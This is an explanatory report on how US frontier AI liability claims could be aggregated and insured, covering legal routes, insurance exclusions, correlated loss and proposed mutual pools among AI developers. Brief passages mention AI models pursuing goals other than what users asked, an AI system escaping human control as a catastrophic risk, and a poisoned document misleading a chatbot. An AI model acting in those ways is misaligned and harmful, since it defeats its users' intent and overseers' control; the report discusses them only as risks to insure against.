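# Pooling and insuring frontier AI liability in the United States

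## Background: how one AI failure can become thousands of claims

Frontier AI liability is legal responsibility for the harm that the most capable general-purpose AI models cause. In the United States, a handful of providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and supply them to others. Deployers are organisations that use a provider's model in their own products or operations. Thousands of businesses pay to do this, using the models to answer customers, screen job applicants, write software and draft documents. When many deployers run the same model, one defect can harm all of their customers in the same week, and the bill may exceed what the provider, the deployers and their insurers can pay. Lawyers, insurers and policy researchers disagree about how courts should combine such claims and who should pay.

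### From the provider to the person harmed

The chain usually starts with a provider that trains a model and sells access to it over the internet. A deployer, such as a bank, connects the model to its own systems. The bank's customer deals only with the bank, has no contract with the provider, and may not know whose model answered her. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from the insurer Chubb, adds datasets, cloud platforms, integrators who fit the parts together, and ongoing updates to the chain. Through an update, a provider can change the model a deployer uses even when the deployer has changed nothing.

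Deployers have few suppliers to choose from. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put Anthropic's share of business spending on model access at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and spending is an imperfect measure of dependence, since Menlo's figures show open-source models taking 4% of the spending but 19% of the usage. Payment records also show businesses relying on the same few suppliers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 44.8% of businesses using the corporate-card company Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. At least half of the businesses that paid for AI must therefore have paid both companies.

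Using two AI providers may be a weak hedge. AI losses can spread even when the providers differ, according to research from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026).

Two years earlier, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) predicted this structure, in which many firms would buy the labour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from a few developers, so that the failure of a single model could affect many applications. The paper also sorts AI harms by cause: a model may not be good enough for the job, it may pursue something other than what its user asked for, or a person may use it to do damage. It expects liability for an incapable or misaligned model to fall mostly on the developer and provider, though a user who should have known the system's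 limits may owe damages too. A person who misuses a model is liable for the resulting harm but is often judgment-proof, meaning that their assets are too small to pay what they owe.

Shared suppliers have already failed, mostly in ordinary software. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, described the AI vendor as a single point of failure for all its customers. It pointed to several ChatGPT outages and to a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, that led to at least 2,300 malicious downloads. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns of failures like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update to a security program crashed millions of Windows computers. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher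 Re warns* cites industry estimates that a November 2025 outage at another large technology provider cost between $5 billion and $15 billion. These are all imperfect guides to AI liability, because a system that stops is easier to notice than a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers, which could do damage for weeks before anyone connects the complaints.

### Four legal routes to compensation

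A person or business that suffers a loss can sue on several grounds, often in the same complaint. The grounds differ in what the plaintiff has to prove and in which losses they cover.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. A plaintiff suing a provider therefore needs evidence of what the company tested before release, what it knew, and what a careful developer would have done, for which there is no settled standard. Weil and colleagues describe the duty as one to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. Courts in most states restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses, and many AI failures cause financial losses without injuring anyone.

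Strict product liability makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller took every care. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the accompanying information, and the injury must come from a foreseeable use. Many states require a plaintiff who claims that a design was defective to show that a safer one was feasible, which brings back much of the argument about whether the seller took enough care. Strict liability also applies only to products. Courts have often treated software as a service, and they have not settled whether an AI model is a product or a service. The limit on recovering purely financial losses generally applies to strict liability as well.

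Breach of contract claims cover financial losses, but mostly between the parties to the contract. A deployer can sue its provider, and a customer can sue the deployer, but the customer usually cannot sue the provider for breach. Contracts also let the stronger party limit its liability. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its total liability at what the business customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and reports comparable terms from other providers. Under such a cap, a deployer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $1 million can recover at most $60,000. The main exception is intellectual property, where the large providers promise to cover their business customers against infringement claims.

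Every state has a consumer protection statute that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Many of these statutes let a consumer sue without proving that the company meant to deceive. Some let the consumer recover a fixed minimum award or a multiple of the actual loss, and many make the losing company pay the consumer's lawyer, so a small loss becomes worth suing over. State attorneys general can sue too. A deployer whose chatbot misstates a refund policy is an obvious defendant. A provider that exaggerated its model's reliability might be another, although some states do not let business customers sue under these laws.

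Two older doctrines are peripheral to the debate. One imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which remain highly risky even with reasonable care. The other makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend it to AI agents acting for a designer or user.

### One lawsuit or thousands

If a faulty model costs 100,000 people $200 each, almost none of them will hire a lawyer. A class action lets a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim, and the outcome binds every member who does not opt out. A judge must first certify the class. In a federal suit for damages, the judge must find, among other things, that the questions common to all members outweigh those specific to each.

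Claims for serious injuries rarely pass that test because they depend on facts specific to each person, such as what a chatbot told a patient, how ill she already was and what her doctor did next. They usually proceed as a mass tort, in which courts handle many individual suits over the same product or conduct together but decide each on its own facts, and each plaintiff has to prove her own damages.

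Courts can coordinate suits of any type. In the federal form, multidistrict litigation (MDL), a panel of judges sends related cases from around the country to one judge, who supervises the exchange of evidence and rules on the disputes they share. Cases that survive are supposed to return to their original courts for trial, but most settle or fail first, often after a handful of test trials has helped both sides estimate what a claim is worth. One MDL can include both class actions and individual injury suits, and some states, including California, run their own versions. Judges have only begun to decide which of these forms they will accept in the pending AI suits.

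Grouping claims does not change the underlying harm, but it matters a good deal to insurers because more people claim and the payments come due together.

### How a liability policy pays

In return for a premium, a liability insurer promises to pay what the policyholder legally owes to others, and usually the cost of defending the suit. The policyholder pays the first part of any loss, called the retention. This spares the insurer small claims and gives the policyholder a reason to be careful. Insurers worry about moral hazard, which means that policyholders may take less care when someone else pays for the harm.

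Above the retention the insurer pays up to a limit, and most policies have two. The per-claim limit caps the payment for a single underlying error; the aggregate limit caps everything the insurer pays in the policy period. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives an example. A technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit suffers a data breach that affects 100,000 customers, and 50 separate lawsuits follow. The insurer owes at most $5 million, because all 50 come from one event. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks.)

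Exclusions remove whole kinds of loss. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which covers much of what people fear from advanced AI. For smaller accidents he names three policies that might respond:

- Technology errors and omissions cover, if a negligently built AI agent gives wrong information or makes a bad transaction.
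- Commercial general liability cover, if an AI agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property.
- Cyber cover, in unusual cases, if an AI agent opens a security hole or worsens a data breach.

Even the people who sell insurance policies can be unsure which one pays for an AI loss. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four such losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a provider. They said that each involves different policies, but *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that they did not say which.

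Most policies do not mention AI. RAND researchers read insurers' regulatory filings and concluded that most of the market had not declared a position, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). When a policy neither names nor excludes AI losses, which is called silent cover, the insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Even an explicit exclusion can be hard to apply, because an insurer may struggle to prove that AI played any part in, for instance, a cyberattack, as cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff observed in Tufts Now.

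Insurers pass part of their own risk to larger companies by buying reinsurance. These companies collect such risks from many places, so the global industry can absorb the losses from a local hurricane.

### Why insurers want independent risks

Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about 20 deployers claim in a typical year, the insurer pays about $20 million, and it almost never pays more than $35 million in a year. Now suppose all the losses come from one shared cause that has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The yearly average is still $20 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. Premiums can cover the independent losses, but to cover the shared one the insurer would have to keep close to $2 billion available, and investors would want a return on that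 money every year.

Insurers call this second pattern correlated loss. Real AI losses will fall somewhere between the extremes. Reinsurance helps less than usual here because it depends on disasters staying in one place. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re expects flaws in widely used models to cause losses across industries and countries at once (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an upstream failure that produces a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*). Aon was still warning of systemic losses in November 2026 (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

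Brokers profit from selling cover, so their claims deserve some discount. But Anthropic told prospective investors much the same in October 2026. Its IPO filing warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The filing also discloses that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

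### An illustration: the $2 billion update

In this invented example, a provider updates a model that 2,000 deployers use for customer service. The updated model starts promising customers refunds and warranties that the deployers never offered. Each deployer loses or owes $1 million before it notices, either by honouring the promises or by losing in court to customers who relied on them, for a total of $2 billion.

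The elements of this scenario are fairly ordinary. Kharazian found that customer-support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending he could assign to a department in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re has described a similar loss, in which a chatbot makes wrong warranty commitments without any breach of the system, as falling outside the usual triggers for cyber and liability cover, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. The $2 billion figure is also well below the estimates for the November 2025 outage.

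Real deployers would not all lose the same amount, and some would catch the error on the first day. Nothing like this has happened yet. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deployers barely appear in a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits.

Still, the case shows that policy limits don't cap the total when a loss is spread across many policies. If all 2,000 deployers sue the provider, its insurer may be able to treat the suits as one claim and pay one limit. But the deployers hold 2,000 separate policies, and no clause in any of them caps the combined payout. If each policy has a $100,000 retention and enough cover for the rest, the deployers bear $200 million of the loss and their insurers owe $1.8 billion. If those policies exclude AI, the deployers bear the whole loss and can recover little from a provider whose contracts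 cap its liability at a year's fees.

People have proposed several ways to deal with such a loss. Some expect private insurers to build a market for AI cover over time, as they did for cyber risk. Trout wants a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover the major AI developers for catastrophic harm. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, a government promise to pay part of the losses above a set level. Weil and colleagues would widen liability by making it strict for some AI harms, and would require insurance for some uses. Their opponents would narrow liability because they fear that open-ended damages will keep useful products off the market.

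## The view that private insurers will build the market, as they did for cyber risk

People who trust private insurers to cover AI see the current exclusions as the first stage of a new market. In their account, insurers exclude an unfamiliar risk from ordinary policies because they cannot price it. Businesses notice the gap, a few specialists sell a separate policy to fill it, and insurers learn from the claims what the risk costs. Larger insurers then join and coverage limits rise. CSIS, which doubts that this will happen fast enough, calls cyber insurance the industry's dominant model for what comes next in AI, and Semafor called it a roadmap. If they are right, Congress can leave ordinary AI losses to private insurers.

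The exclusions matter to this argument because a business that thinks its general policy covers AI has no reason to buy a second one. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, published a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 60% of the medium and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. Over 90% of all respondents said they would value such cover, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The Geneva Association itself found that willingness surprisingly high and advised caution, which is sensible because respondents did not have to commit any money.

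### How cyber cover developed

Insurers sold the first policies for internet liability in the late 1990s. These policies had small limits, and few companies bought them. Meanwhile, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms for much of the US industry, was narrowing its general liability form. In the early 2000s it changed the form so that electronic data no longer counted as tangible property, and in 2014 it added optional exclusions for data breaches.

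State law helped create demand for cyber insurance. California began requiring companies to tell customers about stolen data in 2003, and other states followed. These laws gave thousands of businesses the same fairly predictable expense, which is the kind insurers prefer to cover. AI has no close equivalent to these laws so far.

Silent cover survived longest in property insurance. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide, and some of them claimed on property policies written without malware in mind. The drugmaker Merck sought about $1.4 billion, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a war exclusion did not bar the claim. Before that ruling, Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance marketplace, had set a 2020 deadline for its members to state whether their property policies covered or excluded cyber losses, according to Leung, Zhang and colleagues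 (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*.

According to Semafor, insurers also lost heavily on early separate cyber policies, which they had priced with little history to go on. They then raised premiums, narrowed the cover and built better models. By the mid-2020s, businesses worldwide were paying roughly $15 billion a year for cyber insurance. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to check their customers' security. Whether the insurance made anyone more secure is still disputed.

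### Insurers write AI out of standard policies

The first stage, in which insurers exclude the risk, has gone faster for AI than it did for cyber. Wilkins reported in *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* that three major insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

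Many insurers can borrow ISO's wording for excluding generative AI from commercial general liability policies. These exclusions took effect on January 1, 2026, as endorsements, which are optional amendments to a policy. The broader one, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and offences such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. A narrower one, CG 40 48, removes cover only for such offences.

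W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much wider exclusion, often described as "absolute". It bars coverage for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. CSIS points out that the exclusion applies even if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI played a part. Suppose a client sues an accounting firm over a botched audit and mentions in passing that a junior employee summarised some invoices with a chatbot. The insurer could cite that sentence to refuse a claim that is otherwise about ordinary carelessness.

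State regulators have mostly let insurers do this. They approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damages, according to an April 2026 report in The Information that CSIS relies on. But an approved exclusion may never appear in a policy. AIG obtained permission and said it had no current plans to use it. RAND's finding that most of the market had not declared a position also suggests that exclusions were not yet widespread. CSIS expects that AI exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals.

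Some insurers instead use a sublimit, which caps coverage for AI losses at a small fraction of the policy's limit. A business that checks only for exclusions could easily miss it.

A widely reproduced table, from the broker Aon by way of the Geneva Association, overstates how much insurers' retreat from AI risk affects buyers. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance, and CSIS counts 13 of the 112 combinations as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. But a buyer needs only one policy to cover each kind of loss. Employment cover, for example, isn't expected to pay for a patent suit, whether or not AI is involved. The table is also hard to reconcile with CSIS's own statement that most current policies are generally agreed to cover AI.

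These exclusions may already apply to AI agents. Berkley's wording covers any use of AI, and an agent built on a language model is a use of generative AI on any ordinary reading. Insurers would hardly need a separate form for agents, though they may write one anyway. Leung and colleagues track one further exclusion that the trade press expects but no insurer has published, and they class the affected risks as silent until the wording appears.

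### Silent cover and the duty to defend

Where a policy has no exclusion, the dispute is about what caused the loss. Leung and colleagues think the cause will be harder to establish for AI than it was for cyber. With a cyber loss, the question was usually whether a hack caused the damage. AI might be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background. For instance, a poisoned document that misleads a company's chatbot could count as a cyber intrusion or a technology error, and that classification determines which policy covers the loss.

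Silent cover can be valuable even before a court awards damages. Under most general liability policies, the insurer has a duty to defend, so it must pay for lawyers once a complaint alleges something the policy might cover, even if the allegation proves groundless. With thousands of plaintiffs, the legal bills alone can be enormous.

Families and school districts have sued Meta and other platforms for designing products that they say addict children. Meta's insurers went to court in Delaware to establish that they did not have to defend the company. General liability policies cover accidents, and the insurers argue that deliberately building a feature to hold a child's attention is not an accident. If a court accepts that argument, the company must pay for its own defense from the start, even if its policy has no technology exclusion.

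Providers face similar complaints. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, and insurers could give the same reply to a complaint that blames a chatbot's design. Plaintiffs who want an insurer to pay therefore have a reason to plead carelessness as well as intent. The faulty update in the $2 billion example is much closer to an accident. But an unauthorised refund is neither an injury nor property damage, so the provider and its deployers would need technology errors and omissions cover or one of the new AI policies.

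### What the specialist policies pay for

Some of the new policies are ordinary liability insurance. Others cover performance and pay when a model falls below a measured standard, without anyone having to sue.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold performance cover under the name aiSure since 2018. The cover mainly addresses model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data. For example, a lender's screening tool might be guaranteed to catch 95% of bad applications but catch only 85% after interest rates and borrowers' behavior change. The policy would pay toward the shortfall. According to CSIS, Munich Re covers a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. This sort of contract suits a narrow tool with a measurable task, but it is hard to see what the equivalent number would be for a general assistant that drafts contracts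 and answers customers.

Liability cover specifically for AI is much newer. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy backed by Lloyd's insurers that covers claims arising from hallucinations and other model errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, followed in July 2025; it assesses AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them. Testudo focuses on lawsuits against businesses over their use of generative AI, and it compiles data on these cases. In June 2026, CFC, a London specialist, added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines, including its technology policies.

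CSIS puts the highest limits on these products at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, which is enough for many deployers. Each deployer in the $2 billion example lost $1 million, and even a modest AI policy would have paid most of that.

It is less clear how reliably the insurers will pay. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions, and counted a threat as covered if the insurer named it in its public materials. They describe the result as an upper bound, since an insurer that advertises cover for hallucinations may offer narrower terms in the contract. They also found that the sellers specialise, some in drift and others in intellectual property or deepfakes. This is roughly what one would expect of a young market if AI insurance is developing as cyber insurance did. It also means that a buyer with several AI risks may need several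 policies.

### The Geneva Association's test of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist for judging whether a private market can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published its nine criteria in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in a 2025 report. The report's summary lists three as the most serious problems: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

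| Criterion | What the Geneva Association found for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Without systematic validation, it is hard to tell chance failures from built-in ones |
| Maximum possible loss | Serious problem: bad code could disrupt many services, and a failure may persist for a long time |
| Average loss | Serious problem: single incidents can be very costly, and costs vary widely by use and industry |
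| Loss frequency | Too little data now, but enough claims likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Serious problem: insurers struggle to verify the risks and how businesses manage them |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty pushes up prices, which smaller businesses may not be able to afford |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Policymakers may object to insuring harmful or biased content |
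| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS reports the result in two incompatible ways. One passage lists loss frequency among the three failures, and another lists average loss, as the Geneva Association does. The discrepancy matters because time alone would fix a problem of frequency. As more people use AI and make claims, insurers would get the statistics they need. Time might not fix a high average loss, because even if better statistics let an insurer set the right price, that price might be more than customers will pay.

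To show how unpredictable the average loss is, CSIS lists losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed a passenger because of its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison is a little unfair because it mixes losses that belong to different lines of insurance. For example, the list includes $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals using a deepfake, a fraud loss that a crime insurer would handle. The range within each line would be much narrower, although nobody has enough cases yet to say by how much.

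Information asymmetry looks the easiest of the three to repair. A deployer knows which model it uses and whether anyone checks the output, but its insurer mostly doesn't. The firms that most want cover may also be the worst risks. In the Geneva Association's survey, firms that had suffered severe AI failures wanted insurance more than other firms did. The report suggests that insurers should require audits, outside certification, incident reporting and limits on use as conditions of cover. AIUC's standard is an attempt at this, and underwriters at Beazley already ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI.

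The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. It also judges older, narrower AI systems to be relatively insurable, which is consistent with Munich Re offering AI coverage in 2018. Insurers can still cover a risk that fails one of the insurability criteria. If the maximum loss is unbounded, for example, an insurer can limit what the policy pays and leave the policyholder to bear any loss above that limit.

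### The capacity objection

That remainder is the main problem for the private-market view. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers, where capacity means the capital that insurers are willing to put at risk on a given type of loss. By contrast, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of property cover, according to CSIS.

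The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. The newspaper's sources were unnamed people familiar with the policy, and another such person said the true amount was much lower. The figure is also more than a year old. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* describes the cover as a small fraction of what the pending lawsuits might require.

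OpenAI has discussed insuring itself through a captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI said at the time that it did not have a captive and was evaluating different structures. A captive can help a company set money aside and buy reinsurance, but unless reinsurers take part, the money is still the company's own and one large claim can exhaust it.

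In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that one insurer or the whole industry might lack the capacity to cover a severe incident. Anthropic also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies write these risk factors partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so they list a wide range of risks. This filing also mentions existential risks to humanity, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

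Anthropic's copyright settlement is firmer evidence because it is an actual loss. A federal judge in San Francisco approved the $1.5 billion deal in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic’s $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Semafor and The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times, that some of the money came from Anthropic's own funds, but the press coverage does not give the insurers' share. If Anthropic had cover similar to the $300 million reported for OpenAI, its insurers could have paid at most a fifth of the settlement. A dispute over pirated books is also an imperfect guide to how insurers would treat a faulty model, since many policies restrict cover for deliberate copying.

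If the provider in the $2 billion example has a $300 million insurance limit, its insurer will pay at most 15% of the losses. If all 2,000 deployers sue, get past the caps in their contracts and prove their losses in full, each will receive $150,000 of its $1 million loss from that insurance, leaving $1.7 billion uncovered. Many technology liability policies also deduct legal costs from the limit, so a defence costing $50 million would reduce each deployer's share to $125,000.

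The deployers can recover the other $1.7 billion only if the provider has enough money of its own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so it could pay the remainder with about 1.3% of that. The leading providers could therefore survive this accident with very little insurance, which somewhat weakens the objection, at least for losses of a few billion dollars. People harmed by a smaller provider, or by an accident fifty times as large, would have much less assurance of being paid. Anthropic also needs cash for its computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

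For the deployers, the individual policy limits are high enough, but the problem is the total that each insurer would owe across its policies. If five specialist insurers had each sold AI policies with a $100,000 retention to 400 of the 2,000 deployers, each insurer would owe $360 million at once after the faulty update. At an average price of $20,000 a year per policy, that would equal 45 years of premiums. An insurer that noticed this in advance would sell fewer policies, or buy reinsurance if it were available.

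### Whether capacity grows with data

Defenders of the private market reply that low coverage limits are normal at this stage. Insurers commit little capital to a risk they cannot measure, and they commit more once they have enough claims data to set prices. US lawsuits involving generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo's data, but from a very low base, because ChatGPT did not yet exist in 2021. The 137% rise in the final year is more informative. Wolfe Research estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against US businesses in 2025. These suits add to the loss history that the Geneva Association found missing.

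This reply is convincing for ordinary deployer losses. Wrong answers, biased screening and broken promises by chatbots should happen often enough for insurers to learn their cost, and customers say they want cover. The main doubt is whether insurers can learn fast enough, since a provider may replace its model several times a year and claims from the old model may be of little use in predicting losses from the new one. Cyber insurers had a similar problem because attackers kept changing their methods. They repriced policies at each annual renewal, which was expensive for customers but kept the market going.

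The reply is much weaker for a single failure that hits thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers can use ten thousand small claims to price small claims, but those claims reveal little about an event that might happen once in fifty years. Even an insurer that knew the exact odds would need enough money on hand to pay for the event. The Geneva Association suggests using simulations in place of historical data, which could give insurers an estimate, though one open to dispute. Cyber insurance offers little reassurance, because after more than 25 years its sellers still exclude war and the failure of critical infrastructure. They have kept the market alive partly by refusing to cover the losses most likely to bankrupt them.

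## The view that AI developers should insure one another

Because outside insurers are reluctant to cover the worst AI accidents, some researchers want the companies that build frontier models to insure each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that these companies form a mutual. Each member would pay premiums into a common fund, which would help pay the claims if one of them caused a disaster. Trout, Kvist and Dattani expect members to take a closer interest in each other's safety once they share the cost of claims.

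Supporters of mutual insurance also think the courts handle AI accidents badly. Lawsuits are slow, and most end with lawyers drafting a settlement, without any expert working out what went wrong. A mutual insurer would have a reason to find out, because the same accident at another member would cost it money again.

All three authors work for AIUC, the AI insurance company, where Kvist is chief executive and Dattani is a co-founder. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think AIUC's warnings may be overstated and point out that it would gain from more demand for specialist AI cover. A mutual of providers might not buy insurance from AIUC, but it would need someone to write standards and assess models, which is AIUC's business.

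### What the mutual would cover and do

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report from AIUC, describes the idea at greater length. Its 37 authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the report states that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers. Ordinary insurers would cover the everyday mistakes of AI agents, and the mutual would cover "societal-scale risks", such as an AI-assisted biological attack, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes human control.

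The report also advises ordinary insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers. That would leave the deployers in the $2 billion example without cover of their own.

The mutual's other work would be to prevent accidents:

- It would enforce safety standards, presumably by charging more or refusing cover to a member that fell short.
- Members would review each other's incidents. After the faulty update, for instance, engineers from the other companies might examine how it got through testing and whether their own tests would have caught it.
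- It would pay for safety research that benefits every member. A provider that develops a better way to test models bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the result, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

Trout has suggested that providers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do in their own programmes. He also sees a weakness in the plan. Courts in negligence cases tend to compare a company with its industry's usual practice, so a mutual that insured the whole industry could limit claims by keeping that practice modest. It would have an incentive to make laggards meet the standard but might not have one to raise it. This is one reason he prefers strict liability.

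The preferred precedent for this view is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that US nuclear operators formed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages, while claims from the public fall under a separate scheme that Congress created. The mutual is therefore good evidence that competitors can inspect each other, but weaker evidence that they will pay for harm another member causes to the public.

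### Friedman's rule for firms that cannot pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would reach a similar result by changing the law. If a provider caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier providers would have to pay the rest. He borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay claims against an insolvent one. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

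In the simplest version, the rivals owe nothing until the responsible company has paid all it can. A provider as rich as Anthropic would pay the whole $2 billion itself. If a smaller provider with $500 million caused the same loss, its rivals would owe the remaining $1.5 billion.

Friedman has doubts about letting the responsible company fail. The company might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might end up with someone less scrupulous. He therefore considers triggers that would apply earlier, such as any judgment above a fixed sum. The rivals' money could then be a loan to the company.

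Friedman's rule would not itself create an insurer, but he expects that providers would want protection from their new liability and might set up a mutual to get it. He acknowledges that the rule would do very little if courts rarely held providers liable.

### Afroze's pools for vendors and deployers

In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, an AAAI symposium paper, Afroze (2026) proposes including deployers as well, with separate pools for finance, healthcare and human resources. Membership would eventually be compulsory for larger users and suppliers, such as employers that use AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members with better safety practices, such as regular bias audits, would contribute less.

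Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving that anyone was at fault. The pool might pay a fixed amount for some harms, such as discrimination by a hiring system, and then recover the money from a member that had been negligent or broken the pool's rules. This would be much quicker than suing, but the pool would have to decide what counts as harm. That could be hard in hiring cases, because a rejected applicant may never know whether she would have got the job under a fairer system.

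Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim. All the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would pay the rest. Sharing works best if the pools have large losses in different years. They might not, because a bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all use the same model.

| | Trout, Kvist and Dattani | Friedman | Afroze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares the cost | Frontier providers | Frontier providers | Vendors and deployers in a sector |
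| What triggers payment | A member's liability for a catastrophe | Damages beyond what the responsible firm can pay, or another set threshold | Harm from a covered AI system, without proof of fault |
| When members pay | Before a loss and, if necessary, after it | After a loss | Mostly before a loss |
| New legislation | Helpful | Necessary | Necessary |

### How shipowners divide a large claim

Afroze's model is the protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer that covers shipowners' liability for injured crew, damaged cargo, pollution and similar losses. British shipowners formed the first in 1855, after a new law exposed them to liabilities that marine insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now belong to an international group that covers more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

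A club keeps the small claims and shares the large ones. The layers for 2026/27, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026 27*, are as follows:

| Part of a single claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through a shared pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further $1 billion of cover that the clubs buy together |

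Suppose a tanker causes $500 million of damage. Its club pays $10 million, the clubs together pay $90 million, and the reinsurance pays the other $400 million. If the damage were $4 billion, $650 million would remain after all four layers. The clubs could then collect that money from shipowners around the world, up to a limit. Afroze puts the ultimate ceiling at about $9 billion in 2025/26.

The clubs also jointly own a reinsurer, Hydra. In 2025/26 it reinsured the pool for the part of a claim above $30 million, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Reinsurance*. Hydra keeps a separate account for each club, so one club's money cannot be used to pay another's debts.

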